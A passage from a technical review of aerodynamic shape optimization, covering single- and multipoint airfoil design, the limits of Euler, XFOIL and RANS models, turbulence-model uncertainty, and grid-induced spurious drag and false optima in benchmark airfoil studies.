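This equation is elliptic where the flow is subsonic, so the solution at each point depends on conditions all around the boundary. Where the flow is supersonic, it is hyperbolic, and disturbances travel only downstream. Morawetz rewrote the problem with the velocity components as the coordinates, which makes the equation linear. She then proved that conditions on only part of the boundary already determine a smooth solution. The shape of the rest of the boundary, inside the supersonic pocket, has to match that solution, and an arbitrary change breaks that match.

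Shock-free airfoils exist for many combinations of speed and lift, and a designer can move from one to another by changing the shape in just the right way. An arbitrary change, such as a manufacturing error or a slight increase in speed with the same airfoil, will not lead to another shock-free flow.

The theorem also does not give the strength of the new shock. Chen reports that Garabedian and Korn showed in 1971 that small changes to a continuous potential flow produce only weak shocks, and a weak shock causes very little drag. Morawetz's result implies that a shock-free optimum will generally acquire wave drag if the speed changes in either direction (at least until the aircraft is so slow that the pocket disappears), but not how quickly that drag will rise. The rate depends on the airfoil, and optimizing at only one Mach number does not favor airfoils whose drag rises slowly.

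This is purely point-tuning, because the theorem concerns the exact equations. Poole and colleagues report that one shock usually forms above the design Mach number and two form below it.

Practical designers reached a similar conclusion. According to Mason's *Configuration Aerodynamics* (2006), Richard Whitcomb developed the supercritical airfoil in a slotted-wall wind tunnel at NASA Langley. Its blunt nose and flattened upper surface keep the pressure nearly constant in the supersonic pocket, which ends in a weak shock. Chen credits Morawetz's work with turning engineers toward designs with weak shocks over a useful range of speeds. Harris, in a NASA report on these airfoils quoted by Poole and colleagues, explained that permitting a weak shock reduces the penalties away from the design point.

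### Drela's experiment with the RAE 2822

Morawetz's theorem assumes that air has no friction. MSES includes a boundary layer, so Drela's transonic runs show whether the same thing happens with friction. He started from the RAE 2822 airfoil at Mach 0.74, a lift coefficient of 0.733 and a Reynolds number of 2.7 million. Wind-tunnel data exist for this condition. The airfoil is partway into its drag rise, but the shock is not yet strong enough to separate the flow.

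Besides lift and two edge angles, Drela constrained the strain in the wing's skin, after a limit on thickness at a single station had let the rest of the structure become too thin. Strain is the fraction by which the skin stretches when the wing bends. For a unit bending moment and a unit stiffness of the material, it is

ε = (y − y₀) / ∮(y − y₀)² t ds,

where y is the height of the skin, y₀ the height about which the section bends, t the thickness of the skin and s the distance along it. If the airfoil becomes twice as thick, the numerator doubles and the denominator quadruples, so the strain halves. Drela fixed the root-mean-square strain and counted only the skin from 15% to 65% of the chord, where the main structural box sits. In effect this fixed the average thickness of the box and ignored the rest of the airfoil.

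With 40 free variables, the optimizer reduced the drag coefficient by 66 counts (37%), from 0.0178 to 0.0112, leaving no shock or wave drag. Drela called the reduction "partially illusory" because it held mainly near Mach 0.74.

A slight bump near the middle of the upper surface had eliminated the shock by gradually slowing the air over the rear of the supersonic pocket. The optimizer had also flattened the surface ahead of the bump. At lower Mach numbers, this flattened part made the air expand strongly and then slow in a strong shock, so drag was considerably higher than before the optimization. At higher Mach numbers, the air accelerated past the bump into another strong shock, and drag rose rapidly.

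The tuning was less extreme than on the DAE-11, but the optimizer had again worked on the smallest feature that mattered for drag, which in this case was the region where the shock meets the boundary layer.

### Two and four sampled Mach numbers

Drela next minimized a weighted average of the drag at several Mach numbers, with the lift coefficient and the other constraints unchanged.

| Sampled Mach numbers | Relative weights | Upper surface | Drag over the range of speeds |
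|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 | One bump near mid-chord | Low near 0.74, higher than the original at lower speeds, steep rise above |
| 0.68, 0.74 | 1, 2 | Two bumps | Still visibly tuned to the sampled speeds, no gain above 0.74 |
| 0.68, 0.71, 0.74, 0.76 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | Four slight bumps | An attractive improvement, with a later drag rise |

The four-point airfoil looked smooth, but a plot of the waves in the supersonic pocket revealed bumps on its surface. Each bump sat where the shock would meet the surface at one of the sampled speeds. At Mach 0.76 the shock had moved back to the fourth position, and the three bumps ahead of it were inside the pocket, each producing a fan of expansion waves.

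The four-point airfoil was nevertheless a real improvement in MSES's calculations. Drela swept the Mach number, so the comparison included speeds the optimizer had never sampled. The largest benefit was a higher drag-divergence Mach number, which would let an aircraft cruise faster before the drag climbs. Mach 0.76 was above the highest speed in the earlier runs and had three sevenths of the weight in the optimization. A tall bump that suited Mach 0.68 would have disturbed the supersonic pocket at 0.76, which probably explains why the bumps stayed so small.

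Drela still found several faults in the four-point airfoil. The lower surface had a hollow ahead of the structural box, the trailing edge was rather thin over the last tenth of the chord, and the airfoil had a stronger nose-down pitching moment. His constraints covered none of these. The strain limit ignored the skin in front of and behind the box, and he had not fixed the pitching moment as he had for the DAE-11. When the hollow first appeared, in the one-point run, he noted that it helped the airfoil carry lift on its lower surface but might be impractical to build. Some of the four-point gain may therefore disappear once a designer rules these features out. As with the DAE-11, he expected denser sampling to remove the bumps.

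These results also rest on MSES alone. Drela compared the code with measurements for the original RAE 2822, but not for the optimized shapes.

### Letting the optimizer choose the speed

The NASA work and Drela's both addressed the problem by examining more than one speed. Poole and colleagues instead looked for an objective that would favor a weak shock without the extra flow calculations.

Poole and colleagues first repeated the familiar result with an inviscid code and 12 design variables. Starting from the NACA 0012, a simple symmetric airfoil, at Mach 0.75 and a lift coefficient of 0.56, the optimizer cut the drag from 234 counts to 11 and removed the shock. When they optimized for Mach 0.73 as well, with equal weight on each speed, the drag was 12 counts at both. This second airfoil may still have had very weak shocks, though they could not rule out that these were gradual compressions.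 Both airfoils performed poorly away from the conditions they were optimized for.

They then let the optimizer vary the Mach number as well as the shape, and maximized a measure of how far a jet can fly on its fuel, M C_L/C_D. The weight to be lifted stays the same at any speed, so they held M²C_L at a constant value l. They also added a term κC_L² to the drag. It represents induced drag, the drag that a real wing of limited span incurs by producing lift. Substituting C_L = l/M² shows that maximizing the range means minimizing

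M C_Dw + κl²/M³.

The second term falls as the aircraft flies faster. By Lock's rule, both the wave drag and its slope with Mach number are zero when the shock first appears, so flying slightly faster at that point always improves the objective. The best design therefore has some wave drag. Without induced drag (κ = 0), the second term vanishes and there is no benefit in flying fast enough to form a shock.

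The computed results mostly fit this reasoning. With κ = 0, all of the optimized airfoils were shock-free. With κ = 0.1, they had shocks at all four values of l that Poole and colleagues tried, and their wave drag was lower than that of the NACA 0012 at every Mach number in the sweep. With κ = 0.015, the airfoils were generally shock-free, perhaps because the expected shock was too weak to see.

Since κ = 1/(πA), where A is the wing's aspect ratio (its slenderness), κ = 0.1 corresponds to an aspect ratio of about 3 and κ = 0.015 to about 21. Airliners fall between these values, often around 10, so it isn't clear from these runs how strong a shock the method would produce for one. The comparison with the drag-minimized airfoils also somewhat favors the range-optimized ones. Those with κ = 0.1 had design Mach numbers of 0.78 to 0.79, which partly explains why their drag rose later than that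 of an airfoil designed for 0.75. The code was also inviscid, so the only penalty for a shock was wave drag. In real air, the shock would also have thickened the boundary layer.

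## What inviscid and simplified viscous models leave out

In an Euler code, most of a transonic airfoil's drag comes from the shock, so the optimizer reduces drag mainly by weakening the shock. Some ways of doing this would make the flow separate from the surface in real air. The Euler equations don't model the boundary layer, so the computed drag can be as low for these shapes as for good ones.

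### Why a steep pressure rise costs nothing without friction

Lift comes from the pressure difference between the lower and upper surfaces, added up along the chord. On a transonic airfoil, the pressure over the upper surface is low ahead of the shock. To weaken the shock without losing lift, an optimizer can reduce this suction and generate more of the lift further back, which engineers call rear loading. It can extend the low pressure along the upper surface and hollow out the rear of the lower surface to raise the pressure there. The pressure on the upper surface must still rise to roughly that of the surrounding air by the trailing edge (pressure recovery). The further back the suction extends, the steeper this rise has to be.

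In two-dimensional flow without friction or shocks, the steepness of the pressure recovery does not affect drag. The forward force from pressure on the rear of the airfoil exactly cancels the backward force from pressure on the rest, whether the recovery takes half the chord or a twentieth.

Friction changes this because it slows the air near the surface. At low speeds, a pressure rise of Δp reduces the square of the speed by 2Δp/ρ, for slow and fast air alike. Air in the boundary layer that moves at half the speed of the air outside has a quarter of its kinetic energy. A pressure rise that uses up a quarter of the outside air's kinetic energy therefore slows the outside air by only 13% but stops the slower air completely. In a turbulent boundary layer, eddies carry fast air toward the surface and pull the slow air along. In a steep recovery, the pressure rises over too short a distance for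 this mixing to keep the slow air moving, so the flow separates.

A thickening boundary layer increases drag even before it separates. Its momentum thickness θ measures how much momentum the air has lost to friction. For an airfoil without a shock, the entire drag coefficient equals 2θ/c, where c is the chord and θ is measured far downstream in the wake. At low speeds, von Kármán's momentum equation gives the growth of θ with distance s along the surface:

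dθ/ds = c_f/2 − (H + 2)(θ/u) du/ds.

Here u is the speed just outside the boundary layer, c_f is the local friction coefficient, and H is the shape factor. Where the air slows down, du/ds is negative and θ grows even with little friction. If we ignore friction and fix H at 1.4, a typical value for a turbulent layer, θ is proportional to u^(−3.4). It therefore becomes about 3.5 times as large when the air slows from 1.3 to 0.9 times the flight speed. In a steep recovery, H also rises, which makes θ grow faster, and a turbulent layer separates once H reaches a value between 2 and 3.

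After separation, the outer flow no longer follows the rear of the airfoil. The pressure there stays low, so the airfoil loses part of the forward push that canceled the drag. It also loses much of its lift, because the optimizer had moved that lift to the rear. The aircraft has to fly at a higher angle of attack to make up for this, which strengthens the suction at the front and can bring back the shock the optimizer had removed.

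### Elliott and Peraire's warning

Slooff's *Computational Drag Analyses and Minimization; Mission Impossible?* discusses the problems of minimizing drag with inviscid codes and with codes that add a boundary layer. According to *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range* (Li, Huyse and Padula, 2001), Elliott and Peraire of MIT stated in a 1997 paper on optimization with viscous effects that almost any Euler-based drag minimization of a modern supercritical wing at cruise is "doomed to failure".

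In *Constrained, multipoint shape optimisation for complex 3D configurations*, Elliott and Peraire (1998) used the Euler equations to optimize a wing attached to a fuselage at transonic and supersonic speeds. They concluded that inviscid optimization can be a useful first step, but that most transonic problems need a viscous model to avoid unrealistic pressure distributions.

The two statements are compatible because the value of an Euler optimization depends on the starting shape. An old or crude airfoil at high speed has a strong shock, and the Euler equations describe shocks well enough for much of the predicted gain to be real. A modern supercritical wing at cruise has only a weak shock, and its designer has probably loaded the rear about as heavily as the boundary layer allows. Little wave drag is left to remove, so any large gain that an Euler code predicts probably depends on the code's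 omission of the boundary layer.

Li, Huyse and Padula optimized an airfoil with 20 design variables, starting from the NACA 0012, for Mach numbers from 0.7 to 0.8 and a lift coefficient of 0.4. The average computed drag over this Mach range fell by 68% to 83%, depending on the optimization method. The Euler code left friction drag out of both the original and final figures, which exaggerates the percentage reduction. They chose the Euler equations to finish their tests in a reasonable time (one flow solution took two minutes) and conceded that the airfoils might be "somewhat unrealistic".

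Their airfoils became thinner at the front and thicker at the rear, which leaves less room for the pressure to recover. This looks like a result of leaving out the boundary layer. Yet they point out that Elliott and Peraire got a similar shape in their 1997 paper with a viscous code and only three design variables. A thick rear therefore does not prove that the optimizer exploited the model, and an engineer would have to re-analyze the shape with a viscous code to find out whether it did.

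A viscous code also has to model the right kind of boundary layer, laminar or turbulent. Elliott (1998), in *Aerodynamic Optimization Based on the Euler and Navier-Stokes Equations using Unstructured Grids*, optimized shapes with both the Euler equations and the laminar Navier–Stokes equations. A laminar layer has no eddies to mix faster air toward the surface, so it separates under a much smaller pressure rise than the turbulent layer that covers most of an airliner's wing. An optimizer using a laminar code for such a wing would tend to make the pressure rise toward the rear of the airfoil gentler than it needs to be.

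In a comparison published in 2013, Lyu and colleagues optimized the ONERA M6, a standard swept test wing, using 192 design variables, once with the Euler equations and once with RANS. The two optimal shapes differed significantly. They concluded that the Euler equations alone are insufficient for transonic wings and can be misleading.

### Airfoils optimized with XFOIL and with RANS

Adding a boundary layer fixes this fault, but a viscous code can still omit other physics. *To CFD or Not to CFD?* (Adler, Gray and Martins) uses more than 500 optimizations to compare two codes that omit different physics. XFOIL predicts transition with the e^N method but cannot represent shocks, and its compressibility correction is valid only while the flow is subsonic everywhere. ADflow, a RANS code, represents shocks, but in this study it treated the boundary layer as turbulent from the leading edge.

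Each run minimized drag at a single operating point with a lift coefficient of 0.5. Four coefficients described each surface. The airfoil had to have at least 85% of the cross-sectional area and leading-edge radius of the NACA 0012, and at least 25% of its thickness at every point. Adler and colleagues knew that single-point airfoils are of little practical use, but they used one point because averaging over several conditions would have made the codes harder to compare.

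Adler and colleagues first varied the Reynolds number from 400,000 to 100 million at Mach 0.3, where shocks play no part. XFOIL calculated 20 to 25 counts less drag for the airfoils optimized with XFOIL than for those optimized with ADflow, which was about 30% less at Reynolds numbers of 5 to 10 million. To find the cause, they repeated the optimizations with XFOIL's boundary layer forced to be turbulent from the leading edge. For most Reynolds numbers, the resulting airfoils closely resembled ADflow's in shape and drag. This is good evidence that transition caused the difference, rather than some other disagreement between the codes.

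The size of the saving is less certain. XFOIL both designed the winning airfoils and computed their drag, so any error the optimizer exploited would also affect the comparison. ADflow could not resolve this uncertainty because it assumes a fully turbulent boundary layer, which leaves out the drag reduction from laminar flow.

The optimized shapes suggest that XFOIL's predictions become doubtful at high Reynolds numbers. Below a Reynolds number of about 1 million, the two codes produced their most similar airfoils, because XFOIL's boundary layer could stay laminar without special shaping. As the Reynolds number rose, the XFOIL airfoils became thicker and their thickest point moved back. This kept the pressure falling along more of the surface, which delays transition. Most of these airfoils had more area than the constraint required. But a thick airfoil with its thickest point far back needs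 a steep pressure recovery behind that point, which an Euler code also fails to penalize. XFOIL models the boundary layer, but it is unreliable once large regions of the flow separate. Adler and colleagues expected that above a Reynolds number of 10 million, flow over the real airfoils would probably separate, adding drag that XFOIL did not capture.

With the Reynolds number fixed at 10 million and the Mach number varied from 0.1 to 0.8, optimization with XFOIL produced similar airfoils at every speed because XFOIL could not represent the shocks that should have changed them. Re-analysis with ADflow showed that this did little harm up to Mach 0.65. Beyond that, strong shocks formed on the XFOIL airfoils and drag rose, reaching more than four times that of the ADflow-optimized airfoil at Mach 0.8.

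That comparison somewhat overstates ADflow's advantage, because the optimizer had tuned the ADflow airfoil to be shock-free at exactly Mach 0.8. But a fourfold difference is too large for tuning alone to explain.

Wings for these speeds are usually swept, and crossflow waves often cause transition on swept wings, especially where the pressure falls steeply along the surface. XFOIL predicts only Tollmien-Schlichting waves, but the airfoils optimized with it have the steeply falling pressure that encourages crossflow.

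The results favor XFOIL when the Mach number is below 0.65 and the Reynolds number is below 10 million, and RANS when either number is higher. XFOIL therefore suits model aircraft and many slower, unswept wings, while RANS suits airliners.

The two omissions affect the optimizer differently. In the notation C(x) = T(x) + e(x), if a code leaves out a source of drag, e(x) is negative for shapes with a lot of that drag, and the optimizer moves toward them. This is how XFOIL's missing shocks led to model exploitation. In a fully turbulent RANS code, e(x) is positive for airfoils that could keep a long stretch of laminar flow, so the optimizer avoids them. The resulting airfoil performs about as predicted but misses a possible improvement. Re-analyzing the finished shape exposes missing drag much more readily than a missed improvement, because nothing about that shape reveals the better airfoil.

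### Optima that exist only in the code

Errors in a code can also create optima where none exist. Adler and colleagues started two XFOIL optimizations from the same airfoil, one at an angle of attack of 4 degrees and the other at 5. Both converged properly, but to different shapes. They then computed the drag of a series of airfoils between the two and found ripples of less than one count, with a dip each time the transition point crossed one of the short panels into which XFOIL divides the surface. More panels made the ripples shorter. They called the dips "fictitious optima" and reduced the problem by using as many panels as their version of the code allowed.

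The same question arises for whole wings. Chernukhin and Zingg used an Euler code and obtained seven different optimal wings from 192 random starting shapes. In *Multimodality in Aerodynamic Wing Design Optimization*, Bons, He and colleagues later investigated whether such optima are real by optimizing a plain rectangular wing with the Euler equations, with RANS and with a much simpler potential-flow method. At Mach 0.5 and a lift coefficient of 0.2625, the unmodified wing had 39 counts of drag in the Euler code and 132 in RANS, so the Euler code omitted about 70% of the drag.

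In one set of Euler runs, Bons and colleagues let the optimizer twist the wing and bend it up or down along the span. From 15 random starting shapes, it found five wings with upturned tips and ten with downturned tips. The downturned wings all had similar tips, but the middle of the wing sat at different heights. The two most different of these wings differed in drag by only about 0.01 counts on the coarse grid, which had about 180,000 cells. When the researchers optimized both again on a grid with 1.45 million cells, both turned into the same new shape, which resembled an upside-down spoon. They concluded that the wing had two real optima, one with tips up and one with tips down, and that numerical error on the coarse grid had created the rest.

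A finer grid had the opposite effect when the optimizer varied the chord along the span and kept the wing area fixed. With the Euler equations, nine of ten random starts converged to an elliptical wing, the textbook shape for least induced drag, and the tenth failed for technical reasons. With RANS, the chord became wavy, alternately widening and narrowing from root to tip. The coarse RANS grid produced one such wing, while the finer grid produced two with slightly different waves.

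The waves have a physical explanation. On a flat plate with a laminar boundary layer, the friction coefficient falls as 1/√c, so the friction drag per unit of span grows as √c. Let half the span have a chord of 1 + Δ and the other half 1 − Δ, which leaves the area unchanged. The average friction drag is then proportional to

½(√(1 + Δ) + √(1 − Δ)),

which is always less than 1 unless Δ is zero. For Δ = 0.5 the saving is 3.4%. The boundary layer on this wing is turbulent in RANS, where friction drag grows roughly as c^0.8, and the same change saves about 2.1%. Uneven chords also disturb the lift distribution and increase induced drag. At higher lift, induced drag makes up more of the total, and the optimal wing in RANS was close to an ellipse.

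The waves are not the same kind of error as the extra winglet shapes, but they have no practical value. When Bons and colleagues required the chord to decrease steadily toward the tip, the drag rose from about 129.2 to 129.3 counts. They considered this difference smaller than the model's error and noted that a wavy wing would be harder to build. In the 2019 journal version of the study, they concluded that the multiple optima they found either came from modeling inaccuracies or could be curbed with practical constraints.

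Lyu and colleagues' results for an airliner's wing support the same conclusion. Their RANS optimizations started from several random shapes and reached different local minima, but the drag of these minima differed by no more than 0.1 counts.

### The turbulence model as a source of error

RANS penalizes a steep pressure recovery, but the size of the penalty depends on the turbulence model. The RANS equations describe the average flow, and averaging leaves unknown terms, called Reynolds stresses, for the momentum that eddies carry. A turbulence model estimates these terms with formulas fitted mostly to simple flows. Different models usually agree fairly well where the flow is attached but less well near separation, and an optimizer may have brought the shape close to separation.

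Jofre and Doostan (2021), in *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty*, treated the choice of model as a random variable. They used five common models, each with equal probability, and let the Reynolds number vary between 1 and 10 million. The starting shape was the NACA 0012 at low speed, with a required lift coefficient of 0.375, a fixed cross-sectional area and 40 control points. Their objective was

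E[C_D] + λ V[C_D],

plus a penalty for too little lift or a change in area. E is the average drag coefficient over the random cases and V is its variance. A larger λ puts more weight on consistency.

Jofre and Doostan drew four new random combinations of model and Reynolds number at each step and used their gradients to change the shape, because running every combination would have taken too much computation. Since the combinations kept changing, the optimizer could not settle on a shape that suited only a fixed few. Each step took about four times as much computation as in an ordinary optimization.

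For comparison, they optimized one airfoil with a single model, Spalart–Allmaras, at a Reynolds number of 5 million. It had 96 counts of drag under those conditions. They then evaluated all the airfoils on the same hundred random combinations:

| Objective | Average drag (counts) | Standard deviation (counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Drag with one model at one Reynolds number | 180 | 45 |
| Average drag (λ = 0) | 110 | 44 |
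| Average and variance (λ = 10) | 120 | 20 |
| Average and variance (λ = 100) | 130 | 10 |

The drag of the single-model airfoil nearly doubled outside the conditions it was optimized for. This airfoil had a sharper leading edge than the others, and the air moved fastest in a small region just behind that edge. The leading edge became blunter as λ increased.

Part of the increase from 96 to 180 counts may come from point-tuning rather than reliance on one turbulence model, because the Reynolds number varied too. Ordinary friction probably explains little of the increase. Turbulent friction is roughly proportional to the Reynolds number to the power −0.2, so if all values between 1 and 10 million are equally likely, the average friction is only about 2% higher than at 5 million. Flow separation at some Reynolds numbers or disagreement among the models could explain more. Running all five models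 at 5 million alone would have distinguished the effect of the models from that of the Reynolds number.

The disagreement among the five models has more than one source. The Langtry–Menter model predicts transition, while the other four are ordinary turbulence models, so some of the spread may be due to transition rather than turbulence. Lift also varied from case to case, and the single-model airfoil fell short of the required lift in some cases.

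Averaging over five models makes an airfoil less dependent on the peculiarities of any one, but it doesn't remove errors that all five share. Weighting the models equally is convenient, but one may be much better than another for a particular flow.

Large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger eddies directly and models only the small ones, depends much less on a turbulence model. According to Adler and colleagues, researchers have used it for shape optimization, but only with few design variables and gradient-free methods, which makes it impractical for common use. It is more practical for re-analyzing a finished airfoil, which takes far fewer simulations than optimizing one. An engineer who re-analyzes a RANS design with another RANS code should at least change the turbulence model. Otherwise, both codes may make the same error at the point of separation, and their agreement will be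 weak evidence about the real airfoil.

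## Discretization error, spurious drag and non-unique solutions

A flow code solves its equations only approximately, because it computes a single set of values, such as density and speed, for each cell of its grid. The discretization error is the difference between this result and the exact solution of the same equations. It adds to any error from physics the equations leave out, such as friction in an Euler code, and a better turbulence model does not reduce it.

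### How a grid produces drag

Most aerodynamic codes are second-order accurate, so the error is proportional to the square of the cell width once the cells are small enough. Halving the width then divides the error by four, but it multiplies the number of cells by four in two dimensions and by eight in three dimensions.

Some of the error is deliberate. Many codes calculate the flow between two neighboring cells from the average of their values. This method alone cannot damp waves that alternate from one cell to the next, and such waves form around shocks. In 1981 Jameson, Schmidt and Turkel published a widely used cure called artificial dissipation. For four cells in a row with values w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃, the code passes an extra amount

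d = ε₂(w₂ − w₁) − ε₄(w₃ − 3w₂ + 3w₁ − w₀)

between the middle two. The first term evens out differences much as friction would, and the code makes ε₂ large only near shocks. The second term damps the alternating waves elsewhere. It nearly vanishes where the values change smoothly, so a finer grid has less dissipation.

Dissipation affects drag because it takes energy out of the flow. A two-dimensional flow without friction or shocks causes no drag because the air keeps its total pressure, the pressure it would reach on coming gently to rest. Once its pressure has returned to normal far behind the airfoil, its speed has too, so it has lost no momentum. If something does reduce the total pressure, a formula due to Oswatitsch gives the resulting drag, to a good approximation, as

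D = T_air S / V,

where T_air is the temperature of the surrounding air, V the flight speed and S the rate at which the flow produces entropy.

In a two-dimensional Euler flow, only shocks should produce entropy. Numerical errors produce some too, and it appears in the results as drag. Destarac, Carrier and colleagues (2018), in *An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, call this spurious drag. They attribute most of it to the leading edge, where the pressure changes quickly from one cell to the next. If an airfoil has no shock, all of its computed drag is spurious. The 11 counts that Poole and colleagues' inviscid code computed for their shock-free airfoil must therefore be numerical, unless a weak shock escaped notice. (The test works only in two dimensions, because a real wing also has induced drag.)

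Once an optimizer has removed the last shock from such an airfoil, the true drag cannot fall further. If the computed drag still falls, the optimizer is exploiting the model by finding a shape with less numerical error.

### Minima that the grid creates

The false minima in XFOIL and in the winglet study differed from their neighbors by a count or less. In simpler problems where the answer is known, a false minimum can be much further from it.

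Chen and Fidkowski (2019), in *Output-based mesh adaptation for multifidelity PDE-constrained optimization*, give an example with a single design variable. A stream carries a substance along a line of length 1 while the substance also diffuses. Its concentration u is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, and the Péclet number P measures the strength of the stream relative to diffusion. The task is to find the P that gives the steepest slope at x = 0.76. (The paper describes this as minimizing the slope, but its results fit a search for the steepest one.) The exact slope is

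P e^(0.76P) / (e^P − 1),

which peaks at 1.56 for P = 3.81.

On a grid of eight equal cells, a search that started at P = 40 stopped at 44.6, where the computed slope was 0.50 but the true slope, given by the formula, is 0.001. The stream there is so strong that the concentration rises from 0 to 1 in a layer much thinner than one cell, which makes the computed concentration oscillate nearby. The optimizer had climbed one of these oscillations. A search from P = 20 ended at 3.65, close to the right answer of 3.81. When Chen and Fidkowski adjusted the cells to suit the problem, still using eight, both searches ended close to the right answer.

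Fluid flow can have the same fault. Burkardt, Gunzburger and Peterson (2002), in *Insensitive functionals, inconsistent gradients, spurious minima, and regularized functionals in flow optimization*, studied slow viscous flow through a channel with a bump on its lower wall. They chose a bump, computed the flow over it, and asked an optimizer to recover the bump from the flow. Three coefficients described the bump and a fourth set the inflow. The optimizer minimized

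J = ∫ (u − û)² dy

along a vertical line across the channel, where u is the horizontal speed for the trial bump and û the speed for the target. The best possible value is zero, at the target bump.

They first put the line far downstream. The optimizer reduced J to 3 × 10⁻⁹ with no bump at all, because at this low Reynolds number the bump's effect had died out before the line. This was a badly chosen objective rather than a numerical error. They then moved the line to the back edge of the bump. The optimizer now converged after 44 steps to a wavy bump with J = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and almost no gradient, so it had found a proper minimum of the computed objective. They repeated the run on finer grids to see whether this minimum was real:

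| Cell size | First bump coefficient | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target bump | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.539 | 0.060 |
| 0.167 | −1.461 | 0.360 | −0.084 |
| 0.125 | −1.913 | 0.298 | −0.291 |

A real minimum should converge as the grid cells shrink. This one moved away from the target, and the bump became wavier, so Burkardt and colleagues concluded that the grid had created the minimum. They reported that even the coarsest grid was fine enough to compute the flow accurately, so a designer who tested the grid only on individual flows would have had no reason to distrust it.

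How the code calculates the gradient also affects the search. Differentiating the discretized equations gives the exact gradient of the computed objective, while differentiating the original equations and then discretizing the result gives only an approximation. With the second method, the search stopped after 33 steps at a point that was not a minimum, probably because the direction that should have lowered the objective raised it.

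Burkardt and colleagues removed the false minimum by adding a penalty on steep bumps, (ε/2)∫(dy/dx)² dx, to the objective, where y is the height of the bump. A large ε flattened the bump, and a very small one left the false minimum in place. With ε = 0.0002 the optimizer came near the target, and continuing from there without the penalty gave coefficients of 0.3735, 0.5001 and 0.3747. They could tell which ε worked because they knew the target, but a wing designer would have to guess ε without knowing it.

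### Seven airfoils for one benchmark

In 2013 a discussion group of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) set a benchmark for airfoil optimizers. The task was to minimize the drag of the NACA 0012 airfoil at Mach 0.85 and zero incidence (pointing straight into the flow), using the Euler equations and without making the airfoil thinner at any point. The original airfoil is symmetric and has no lift at this angle, so its drag of about 471 counts is almost entirely wave drag.

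Six groups submitted seven optimized shapes. Their methods had little in common, and the number of design variables in the final runs ranged from 15 to 799. All seven shapes nevertheless had a blunt leading edge, a flat top, a strongly curved rear and a wide angle at the trailing edge.

Destarac and colleagues re-analyzed the shapes with a single code, elsA, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. They planned to compute each airfoil's drag at Mach 0.85 on grids with 256, 512 and 1,024 cells in each direction, then extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. They had expected the work to be "straightforward and dull".

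The plan failed on airfoil 2, from McGill University. The computed drag rose to about 90 counts on a finer grid, which should have reduced the spurious drag. McGill's own group had consistently found about 40 counts with several codes. The calculation did not converge properly on the medium grid. The pressures showed one shock on each side of the airfoil on the coarse grid and two on each side on the finer grids.

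### Two flows around one airfoil

The airfoil could support two flows at the same Mach number. In the low-drag flow, each side has a single supersonic pocket. Away from the surface, the pocket ends in one long shock. Near the surface, the air passes through a first shock that leaves it supersonic, speeds up briefly, and becomes subsonic in a second shock. In the high-drag flow, the pocket splits in two. The air becomes subsonic in a first shock, accelerates past the speed of sound again, and passes through another shock further back.

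Destarac and colleagues suspected that slowing the air in two steps caused both the low drag and its fragility. Two small steps can waste much less energy than one large one, because the entropy produced by a weak shock grows as the cube of its pressure jump. Two shocks, each with half the jump, together produce only a quarter as much entropy as one shock with the full jump. In the split flow, the air also speeds up considerably between the shocks, and the second shock has to reverse this increase too.

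To find where the flow switches, they lowered the Mach number from 0.85 in steps of 0.0001, starting each calculation from the previous solution. On the coarse grid, the flow over six of the seven airfoils jumped from the low-drag to the high-drag solution just below Mach 0.85. The flow over Airfoil 5, from Boeing, changed gradually as a second pocket appeared separately and grew.

They then swept the Mach number down and up on the fine grid for airfoils 2, 5 and 7. Airfoils 2 and 7 showed hysteresis, meaning that the result depends on the direction of the sweep. The low-drag flow persisted to just below Mach 0.85 on the way down, and the high-drag flow persisted to just above it on the way up. Both flows are therefore possible at Mach 0.85, and which one the code finds depends on where the calculation started. Destarac and colleagues concluded that six of the seven airfoils have two solutions,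 although they inferred this for airfoils 1, 3, 4 and 6 from the jumps on the coarse grid.

Kuz'min and Ivanova give a physical explanation for the sudden jump. In a steady flow with shocks, the rear edge of one supersonic pocket cannot touch the front edge of another. When a small disturbance splits a pocket, the two parts therefore cannot separate gradually, and the flow has to jump to a new arrangement. On airfoil 7, the upper and lower sides jumped separately. Over a tiny range of Mach numbers, the upper side had one pocket and the lower side had two, although the airfoil was symmetric and at zero angle of attack.

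For the final comparison, Destarac and colleagues began every calculation at Mach 0.8505 and lowered the speed to 0.85 in two steps. This put every airfoil with two possible flows on its low-drag branch:

| Airfoil | Group | Drag on coarse grid (counts) | Drag on fine grid (counts) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NACA 0012 | – | 473.3 | 471.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | ONERA | 58.3 | 36.7 | 21.6 |
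| 2 | McGill University | 69.0 | 31.8 | 37.2 |
| 3 | University of Toronto | 54.0 | 42.4 | 11.6 |
| 4 | University of Bristol | 106.3 | 86.1 | 20.2 |
| 5 | Boeing | 99.6 | 85.0 | 14.6 |
| 6 | NASA and Stanford University | 84.9 | 44.7 | 40.2 |
| 7 | ONERA | 52.3 | 27.9 | 24.4 |

On the original airfoil, the coarse grid overstates the drag by only about 2 counts, or less than half a percent. Li, Guo and Chen (2018), in *Refinement of Design Variables for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, obtained nearly the same value, 471.69 counts, with a different code, SU2. The same coarse grid overstates the drag of airfoil 6 by 40 counts, and more than half of the drag it computes for airfoil 2 is spurious. The optimized airfoils have much blunter leading edges, and their wave drag is so low that the numerical error is no longer small by comparison. An engineer who tested the coarse grid only on the original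 airfoil would reasonably have trusted it.

The error also changes the ranking. Airfoil 3 ranks second on the coarse grid and fourth on the fine grid, while airfoil 2 does the reverse. An optimizer that used the coarse grid to choose between them would pick airfoil 3, which has 10.6 counts more drag on the fine grid. Its advantage on the coarse grid comes from having 26 counts less spurious drag. This is an instance of the inequality e(a) ≤ e(b) derived earlier.

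Even the fine grid may not rank every airfoil correctly. On the medium grid, airfoil 3 had a drag of 44.5 counts and airfoil 6 had 55.1. If the code were exactly second-order accurate, the drag on an infinitely fine grid would be about 41.7 counts for airfoil 3 and 41.2 for airfoil 6, the reverse of their order in the table. Destarac and colleagues tried such extrapolations but discarded the results because the coarsest grid was too coarse and some airfoils did not follow the expected trend.

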